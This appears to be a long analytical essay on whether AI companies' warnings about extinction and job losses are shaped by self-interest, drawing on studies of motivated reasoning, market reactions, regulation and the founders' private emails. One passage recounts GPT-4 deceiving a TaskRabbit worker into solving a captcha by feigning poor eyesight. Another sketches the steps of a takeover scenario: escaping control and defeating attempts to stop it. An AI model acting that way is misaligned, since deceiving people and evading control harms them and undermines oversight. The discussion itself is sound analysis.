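Telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves, a pattern that also appears in the dispute over AI warnings. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent.

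### Room for bias

Ziva Kunda argued that people believe what they want only as far as reason permits. If so, bias should grow when data and rules constrain them less. The drug trials give this some support. Company trials did no worse than others on most of the standard checks for a badly run trial, and they did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting the treatment), so the bias must come in elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2017) lists possible sources, including how sponsors frame the question, design the study, analyse the data, choose which results to publish and word the conclusions. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in company trials, which makes sense because writing a conclusion allows more freedom than reporting a number.

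This freedom is clearest in an experiment that gave 71 teams of social scientists the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

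*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compared those opinions with the results. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, it found that teams in favour of immigration got more positive estimates than teams against it. The difference was as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates. Five choices, such as whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving each year, explained about two-thirds of the difference.

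This finding is too fragile to rely on. The unadjusted difference was small, and only nine teams were against immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams that didn't fit the pattern, and that the effect loses significance when those estimates are included. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that the critics tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all of them Borjas and Breznau's own or close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusion. The wide spread of answers doesn't depend on the effect of ideology, however. Trained researchers with identical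 data had plenty of room to reach the answer they preferred, whether or not they did so.

The QE studies fit less well with the idea that giving analysts more freedom leads to more bias. Central bankers did tend to choose a different type of model from academics, but adjusting for the type of model usually widened the gap between the two groups' results. None of these studies varied how much freedom the analysts had, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

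There is better evidence that experts with a stake in the result usually shift the estimate of a real effect than that they find an effect where none exists. Academics with no policy to defend also found, on average, that quantitative easing raised output. Companies alone paid for 303 of the most cited trials, and 24 of those went against the sponsor. But if the true effect is close to zero, a small shift can reverse the conclusion. Most of the immigration estimates were near zero, and the average was slightly positive for teams in favour of immigration and slightly negative for teams against it.

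As a rough base rate, a stake makes a favourable verdict about a third more common. Its effect on numerical estimates varies more. Plaintiffs' guesses were about twice as high as defendants', and those two groups had opposite interests. Fabo and colleagues found a wider gap on inflation. Central bankers' estimates of QE's effect on prices by the end of the period studied were 1.39 percentage points higher than academics', when the average across all the studies was only 0.89. As with output, the gap on inflation shrank when Weale and Wieladek gave outliers less weight. If bias had doubled Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction, the corrected figure would still be more than 5 percent. A critic who thinks the danger is negligible needs to show a much larger bias than that or offer an argument about AI itself.

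### Forecasts without precedents

The bias in AI forecasts could well be larger, because forecasters have so much freedom. Drug researchers can count how many patients recovered, and economists can look up GDP, but AI forecasters have no earlier case of a species building machines cleverer than itself. They have to choose a comparison, and their forecast depends heavily on which one they choose. Past machines stayed under human control, which is reassuring, but gorillas lost control of their future to humans, who were more intelligent.

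Breaking the question into steps doesn't remove the freedom. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to surpass people, pursue harmful goals, escape control and then defeat any attempt to stop it. If a forecaster gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 6 percent. At 80 percent per step it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent it is about 1 in 600. None of the individual guesses looks absurd, so a worried forecaster and a sceptical one could each shift every guess slightly towards their own view, without noticing, and reach very different estimates.

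Experts' interests have less room to distort job-loss forecasts, at least over a few years, because economists can study earlier waves of automation and new employment figures come out every month. If interests are distorting both short-range job forecasts and estimates of p(doom), they should distort the p(doom) estimates more.

### When the seller calls the product dangerous

A company that sponsors a drug trial wants the drug to look effective and safe. An AI company has much the same interest when it boasts of what its models will soon be able to do, and the medical figures are a fair guide to how far to discount its claims. This applies to many job-loss warnings, because saying that a program will replace clerks implies that the program works.

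The evidence from drug studies doesn't apply so easily to extinction warnings. Drug companies don't advertise the dangers of their products, and AI companies that behaved like them would play down the risk of extinction. It is unclear whether drug companies play down harms in their trials, because Cochrane found only four papers that compared results on harms, too few to show a difference in either direction. If critics are right that danger helps to sell AI, extinction warnings also serve the seller's interest, but the drug studies can't show that.

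The Bundesbank example suggests that a stake may also produce warnings by drawing employees towards their bosses' beliefs, whether or not those beliefs help sales. If so, staff at a laboratory whose founders fear AI would be more worried than equally informed staff at one whose leaders dismiss the danger. Two papers by German economists are weak evidence for this, but anyone able to survey staff at both laboratories could test it.

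### Scientists who warned about their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments.

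The biologists stood to both lose and gain by calling for a pause. The pause delayed their work in a competitive field, and Berg's research on recombinant DNA later won a Nobel Prize. But they could hope to keep Congress from writing the rules by writing them themselves. There was soon a financial interest too. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method a few months later, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Still, they had no product to sell when they raised the alarm, and it is hard to see a request to stop work as advertising.

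The epidemics they feared never came. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, and most biologists concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated. James Watson, who had also signed the letter, later regretted it.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter also asked for help in finding money for the research, some of which Szilard was doing at Columbia University. Its warning about bombs proved correct six years later, when an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, although a suspicious reader in 1939 could have called the letter a sales pitch for nuclear physics.

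Szilard was right even though he was asking for money, and the biologists seem to have overestimated the danger even though they delayed their own work. Like the biologists, Dario Amodei has asked his whole industry to slow down, but his company, Anthropic, goes on building AI, much as Szilard went on with his research.

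## Whether warnings bring in money, favourable rules or cover

The letter that Leo Szilard helped to write brought in money. Roosevelt's new uranium committee approved $6,000 for experiments at Columbia, a small sum for a government but useful to physicists who needed to buy graphite. Few people believe that Szilard invented the danger to get it. A warning can bring in money even if that was not the reason for giving it, and critics of AI companies often show only that a warning could bring in money, not that money was the motive. Whether it could is still worth checking, because if talk of danger loses a company money, greed is a poor explanation for it, unless the company's leaders wrongly expected to profit.

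### Danger as advertising

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies hoping to become the most valuable in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone. Customers can then infer that it will be useful to them: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". In April she thought company heads had moved on from warning about extinction to warning about job losses, but by September extinction was back in the headlines.

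Warnings about AI help sell it only if people infer from the danger that the product is powerful, and from its power that it is worth buying. Critics mostly dispute the first inference. The linguist Emily Bender told BBC Future, for its article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", that the alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

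The best example of a warning that worked as publicity is in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, which calls this kind of publicity "the best advertising money can't buy". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card described how GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by pretending to have poor eyesight. It didn't mention that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story on television and in *The New York Times* as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

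Harari wasn't working for OpenAI, and unpaid help of this kind is what Lee Vinsel meant by criti-hype. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that doesn't work as advertised, points out that such critics also depend on the hype. For example, if a company says that its product can read people's emotions, and a critic replies that this would be a terrible power to give employers, readers come away believing that it can. This makes the critic's subject more important and gives the company an endorsement from someone who dislikes it. Vice applied the idea to AI doom, after social media and biotechnology, remarking that a technology could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

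Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the claims about the technology are inflated. That was easy to show for GPT-4 and the captcha, because the transcripts existed, but it is much harder to show for a forecast about models that nobody has built yet. A critic who uses the term without trying to show that the claims are inflated is doing what C. S. Lewis complained of, explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. The term also fits outside critics better than it fits Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, who are themselves making the claims about their products.

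The weaker step in the argument is from power to value. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He is accusing the AI companies of hypocrisy, and he suspects that anxiety about AI serves a few large stockholders. But his example also suggests that carmakers don't advertise like this because drivers would buy a different truck. Danger should put investors off too, since they would have to pay for the recalls and lawsuits.

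The comparison is imperfect because a burning truck hurts its buyer, while an AI catastrophe would kill people whether or not they were customers. An office manager who half believes the warning would be no safer if she cancelled her subscription, so it gives her little reason to cancel and may still impress her.

Older industries offer little support for the theory that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, traces the strategy to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase the engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s for what IBM's salespeople spread among customers considering his computers. But IBM made people afraid of a competitor's machines, which is an obvious way to sell one's own. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, concedes that even the nuclear industry always played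 down the catastrophes it might cause. If fear sold powerful technology in general, we would expect the nuclear industry to have used it too.

A company can also profit from danger by selling safety, as Volvo has done with cars. A bank that is nervous about AI might choose the supplier that seems most worried about it, and Anthropic presents itself as that supplier. Warnings seem more likely to bring in customers this way than by making people want a product because it might kill them. This works best when the warnings are about the whole industry, because a company that dwells on its own failures looks less safe than its rivals.

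The enormous growth in AI investment since the warnings became common doesn't show that the warnings attracted it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT drew in money and also made people worry about where AI was heading. Whether companies that don't warn have trouble raising money is a better test, and there is little sign that they do. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement, and Meta has spent as heavily as anyone. Yann LeCun tells people not to worry, and his start-up raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

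### What share prices did

Share prices are a more direct measure of how investors judge a warning. The most dramatic case came from Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, which published an essay on Sunday 22 February 2026 describing an imaginary crisis in 2028. In it, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The companies spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs, and people without salaries stop spending. Unemployment passes 10 percent and the stock market crashes. According to Oninvest, Citrini called this a thought experiment, not a forecast.

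Investors still sold shares on Monday. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 1 percent, software companies fell by more than 4 percent, and bank shares had their worst day since April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that Citrini had misunderstood macroeconomics and how fast businesses adopt technology. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion and wrote that Citrini's essay "brought no new facts to the table". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the fall perhaps the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

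Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, relaying an interview with Bloomberg, reports that Citrini had no bets against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, three companies that the essay named and whose shares then dropped. Such bets were an obvious suspicion, since Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had become known for betting against Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed. Citrini's portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that do well when AI does, and van Geelen said it wasn't built for a financial crisis. These disclosures don't cover the investment firm of his co-author, Alap Shah.

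Citrini gained publicity, which is valuable to a firm that sells research by subscription. Van Geelen said that if he had known how the market would react, "I wouldn't have made it free". He evidently saw that the essay could have made money, but he seems not to have planned the crash.

It is less clear that AI companies gained. The shares that fell belonged mostly to businesses that AI might replace, and a fall in American Express's share price doesn't bring Anthropic any income. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, but The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) points out that Anthropic had just announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language that supports much of IBM's business. So an ordinary product announcement may have hurt IBM more than the story about mass unemployment did.

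Investors were also unusually nervous that month. Advisor Perspectives (2026) had already criticised AI for "trading on vibes and anecdotes" after a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer about coming job losses went viral. The 4,783-word post contained no data showing that millions of office workers would soon lose their jobs. In a calmer market, the two essays might not have moved prices much.

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei, who runs an AI company, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, who runs another, soon agreed. On Monday the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 0.6 percent. The chipmakers Nvidia and Micron lost 3.4 and 5.3 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. In Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), the analyst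 Gil Luria attributed the difference to chipmakers losing orders if progress slows, while the companies that buy the chips can stop building data centres and profit from those they have.

The fall in stocks doesn't fit well with the idea that warnings make investors keener on AI, but it isn't a clean test. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists other reasons to sell that day, including rising oil prices and an expected increase in interest rates. Amodei had also asked for a slowdown, and investors may like hearing that AI is powerful but dislike the suggestion that anyone should build less of it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, so the most useful share prices didn't exist. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and that morning one stock rose and the other fell.

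Anthropic described the danger to potential investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale, published on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also says that a safety incident could bring in regulators, damage the company's reputation and hurt the business.

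American law requires companies to disclose risks, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to include everything. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. But the list does present danger, in a document with legal consequences, as a reason the shares might lose value. In the same prospectus, the founders tell investors that they set up Anthropic largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. In this pitch, as in Volvo's, the danger makes a careful company look more valuable.

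### Rules that hold back rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he had noticed while working for American regulators and named it "bootleggers and Baptists". Some southern towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were closed. Politicians could vote for the ban on moral grounds and also take the bootleggers' money. The Baptists were sincere, and they didn't need to agree with the bootleggers on anything or even meet them.

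The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used "Baptists" for people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity, and "bootleggers" for heads of AI companies who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. He added that some apparent Baptists were being paid to act as Baptists. His own firm invests in start-ups that such rules would burden, so he had a commercial interest in preventing them.

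Yandle's model explains how a law can attract support from people with different motives. It doesn't show whether alcohol is harmful, or who is a Baptist and who is a bootlegger, and the same person can be both. Bootleggers ignored the ban and gained because it closed their competitors. But an AI company usually has to obey a law it asks for, so it gains only if its rivals find obeying harder.

A safety law can favour large AI companies or small ones, depending on whether it exempts the small ones. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's SB 53 does, the start-up pays nothing and the large company still pays $5 million. The law then gives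 start-ups a small advantage until they outgrow the exemption.

Whether a warning could bring in favourable rules therefore depends on which rules follow from it.

| Rule | Who would find it hardest to bear | What a leading company could gain by it |
|---|---|---|
| A government licence to train any powerful model | Newcomers without lawyers or contacts | A good deal of protection from competition |
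| A ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download | Open-source developers, and companies that build on their work | Fewer free alternatives to what it sells |
| Tests and reports for every developer | Small companies | Some protection, depending on the cost |
| Tests and reports only above a revenue threshold | Large companies that don't already do them | Little against start-ups, perhaps something against large rivals |
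| A limit on how capable models may become | Whoever is closest to the limit | Probably nothing, since others can catch up |

Andreessen's accusation is strongest against licensing, which Altman suggested to the US Senate a few weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared. It is weakest against laws with a high revenue threshold, though a company can still gain something from those. Anthropic already published a safety policy before SB 53 required one, so the law added little to its work. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs too, so the law would put few large rivals at a disadvantage. A mild law might also prevent a stricter one, which is what the biologists at Asilomar hoped their own rules would do, but that would benefit every large developer, including those that opposed the mild law.

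People disagree about who would gain from a general slowdown. The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash and had reported bets against Nvidia and Palantir in late 2025, wrote in September that "slowing benefits incumbents" because competition is coming up fast. According to Roytburg, the technology analyst Dan Ives told investors the reverse, that Meta and others can use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down. Each could be right about a different kind of slowdown. The leaders stay ahead if every company has to stop where it is, but they lose their lead if only the most advanced companies have to stop. Chinese companies could gain from either arrangement by not joining it.

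*‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic* (Griffing, 2026) lists Burry's other accusations. He thinks that language models aren't AI, so there is "nothing AI to slow down", that companies need hype to sell shares, and that talk of slowing down provides cover for growth that is slowing anyway. The last accusation would explain why companies might call for a slowdown even if investors dislike the idea, because a company that expects disappointing sales would rather blame caution than a lack of customers. Burry offered no figures for this. If he is right, slower growth should show up in the companies' accounts, which Anthropic will have to publish regularly once it sells shares to the public.

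Critics say that companies also gain influence from warnings. Kherroubi Garcia argues that companies stress the danger of their own models to show that nobody else can be trusted to design or even regulate them. One of his examples is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public because of its abilities, and instead set up a group of organisations to prepare defences against cyberattacks. Holding back a product loses the company sales, at least for a while, but puts it at the centre of any discussion about what to do. The same would happen if the danger were real, since the people who built the model would know most about it.

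### Extinction as a distraction

Kayser-Bril believes that AI companies talk about future dangers so that present ones look small. He considers this a better method than the one cigarette companies used. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and they decided to respond by asking for more research. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Open letters then warned about losing control of civilisation. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that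 they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Some critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate problems don't think the companies are cynical or the danger imaginary. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the business professor Ethan Mollick says people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but complains that this worry leaves no room for other problems, including AI's effect on jobs. On this view, warnings about extinction could be drawing attention away from warnings about unemployment.

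If talk of extinction works as a distraction, people who hear it should worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people online, none of whom took part twice, and balanced each sample for gender and political views. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

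Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten actual news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in content and not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

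The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. With or without the headlines, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

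One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating instead rose by a negligible 0.11 points, and the reported figures suggest that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

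This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightened readers forget about bias and deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming news, since participants read five headlines and answered straight away. They also rated each danger separately and could give every one a ten, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time, so they have to choose. An experiment that shows people headlines can't measure what readers miss when a story about extinction replaces one about biased hiring software.

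*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to research funding, expert attention and regulators' agendas. Extinction did reach those agendas. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that in 2023 it came up in the White House, in Downing Street and before the European Parliament, ahead of a British summit on AI safety that November. The journal *Nature* had already called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. But discussion of extinction can either take time from present harms or bring more time to both. Finding out which happened would require counting hearings, bills and budgets for present harms before and after the warnings, and comparing them with those in countries where the warnings got less attention.

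The history of the AI Act suggests that lawmakers can address both future risks and present harms. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The final 2024 law added them and kept its rules on hiring, credit and policing. When von der Leyen's Commission later proposed loosening the Act, it cited costs and competitiveness, not extinction. A rather speculative fear did distract legislators for a time in a smaller case from the same law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* describes how early drafts on emotion-reading software focused on mass manipulation until campaigners got legislators to look at the harm the software was already doing.

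Even if warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, the distraction might be unintended. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) cites the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people suffer now. Someone can prefer to think about such problems without meaning to hide anything. If companies were deliberately using extinction as cover, they should be happy for staff to talk about it. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points to agreements that OpenAI had departing employees sign, which restricted criticism of the company in general and made no exception for warnings about extinction.

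## What company leaders said as their interests changed

The heads of AI companies have been talking about AI's dangers for more than a decade, in blog posts, interviews and private emails. Because these statements are dated, they can be compared with what each leader stood to gain at the time. If leaders' interests drive their warnings, the warnings should change when those interests change. A leader who is exaggerating should also sound calmer in private messages than in public.

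### Altman before OpenAI

On 25 February 2015 Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his blog, that developing machines more intelligent than people was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was not founded until that December. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, while a superhuman machine might do so even without malice. He argued that a machine could get rid of people because they were using resources it needed, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. Altman couldn't tell whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that they would be dangerous but assume that they would never come or were definitely far off.

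Altman can't have invented this fear to sell ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than seven years later. He may have had other reasons to express it. Elon Musk was already warning people about AI, and in May Altman emailed him about starting a laboratory together. Someone who hoped for Musk's money would have had a reason to express the same fear. The released emails begin in May, so they don't show whether Altman had Musk's money in mind in February.

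By June, Altman had a small financial interest too. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that Altman told a conference that month he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research, and that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to such work. He also said that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was joking, but he evidently saw no conflict between fearing AI and making money from it.

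### What the founders wrote in private

Musk co-founded OpenAI, later left, and sued it in 2024. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI published itself.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit, pay its researchers like start-up employees and support all regulation. A month later he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

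Altman's emails therefore match his blog fairly well, which is evidence that he wasn't exaggerating for strategic reasons. But he was writing to persuade Musk, who already feared AI, so these emails are weaker evidence of his beliefs than a diary would be. The emails also express more worry about who would control AI than about machines with goals of their own. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

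The founders' public and private statements differed more on openness. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Meanwhile, the founders had been praising openness in interviews. But in March, Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* in which he admitted that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology, though he didn't mention recruitment.

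The founders also thought about when to speak. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needs. Critics are right that the founders consider the effect of what they say, but timing a warning carefully doesn't make it false.

The frankest message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, dates from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over who would control a new company. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people at nearly everything. He reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and complained that Altman's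 reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. He also admitted that he and Brockman hadn't objected to Musk's control because they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

In a rare case of people recognizing their own motivated reasoning, Sutskever and Brockman saw that the prospect of money had made them less worried about a danger. Sutskever compared their attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

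In his journal from the same year, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). OpenAI says that Musk quoted the journal selectively and that the entries read very differently in context. Altman also testified, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes him defending the change to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. Semafor reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle what had motivated any of them.

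### Who warned and who didn't

At the end of 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what the heads of technology companies had said about the risk of human extinction from AI. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all warned of it. Most leaders of far larger companies had not. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years as it sold chips for AI.

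Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction served the industry, these people would be among its loudest promoters. He concluded that the AI founders' fear was probably genuine. An employee of one of their companies, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him the same. Some executives at large technology companies did voice concern, however. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google said in an interview that people might lose control of AI.

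A weakness of the comparison is that a start-up and an established firm want different things. A start-up without a product has to convince investors and recruits that its work is momentous. Microsoft already has customers, and new rules could make it harder to sell to them. Both could be saying what helps their business. This objection applies less to Demis Hassabis, who signed the statement even though he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and hasn't had to seek outside investors for it since.

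Lovely has better evidence that large companies have an interest in keeping people calm about AI. He cites Cade Metz's account in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Lovely also cites reports that Google co-founder Larry Page privately believes AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist".

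The founders who did warn became more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer that he didn't expect humanity to die out and that the future would be great. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to the labour market. In October Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, which he wrote partly to correct his reputation as a doomer. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on them, but he accepts that they may have changed their minds as AI developed.

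Two explanations fit Altman's record up to 2024. The cynical one is that he talked up extinction while OpenAI needed money and talent, then dropped the subject once caution did the company more harm than good. He may instead have been frank in 2015 and guarded later. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect that he would start warning again in 2026, when he had far more to lose.

### The job forecasts of 2025 and 2026

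Forecasts about jobs changed direction faster. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that within one to five years half of entry-level office jobs might disappear because of AI, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. He urged companies and governments to stop "sugarcoating" this. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

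In June 2025, Altman warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish. He partly retracted this in May 2026, when he told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* contrasts this with a speech at the Vatican in the same week, in which Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah described "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale".

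In May 2026, Altman admitted a mistake about speed, but he was also largely returning to an opinion he had published long before OpenAI prepared to list its shares. He had written in *The Intelligence Age* that most jobs would change more slowly than people think and that he had no fear of running out of things to do.

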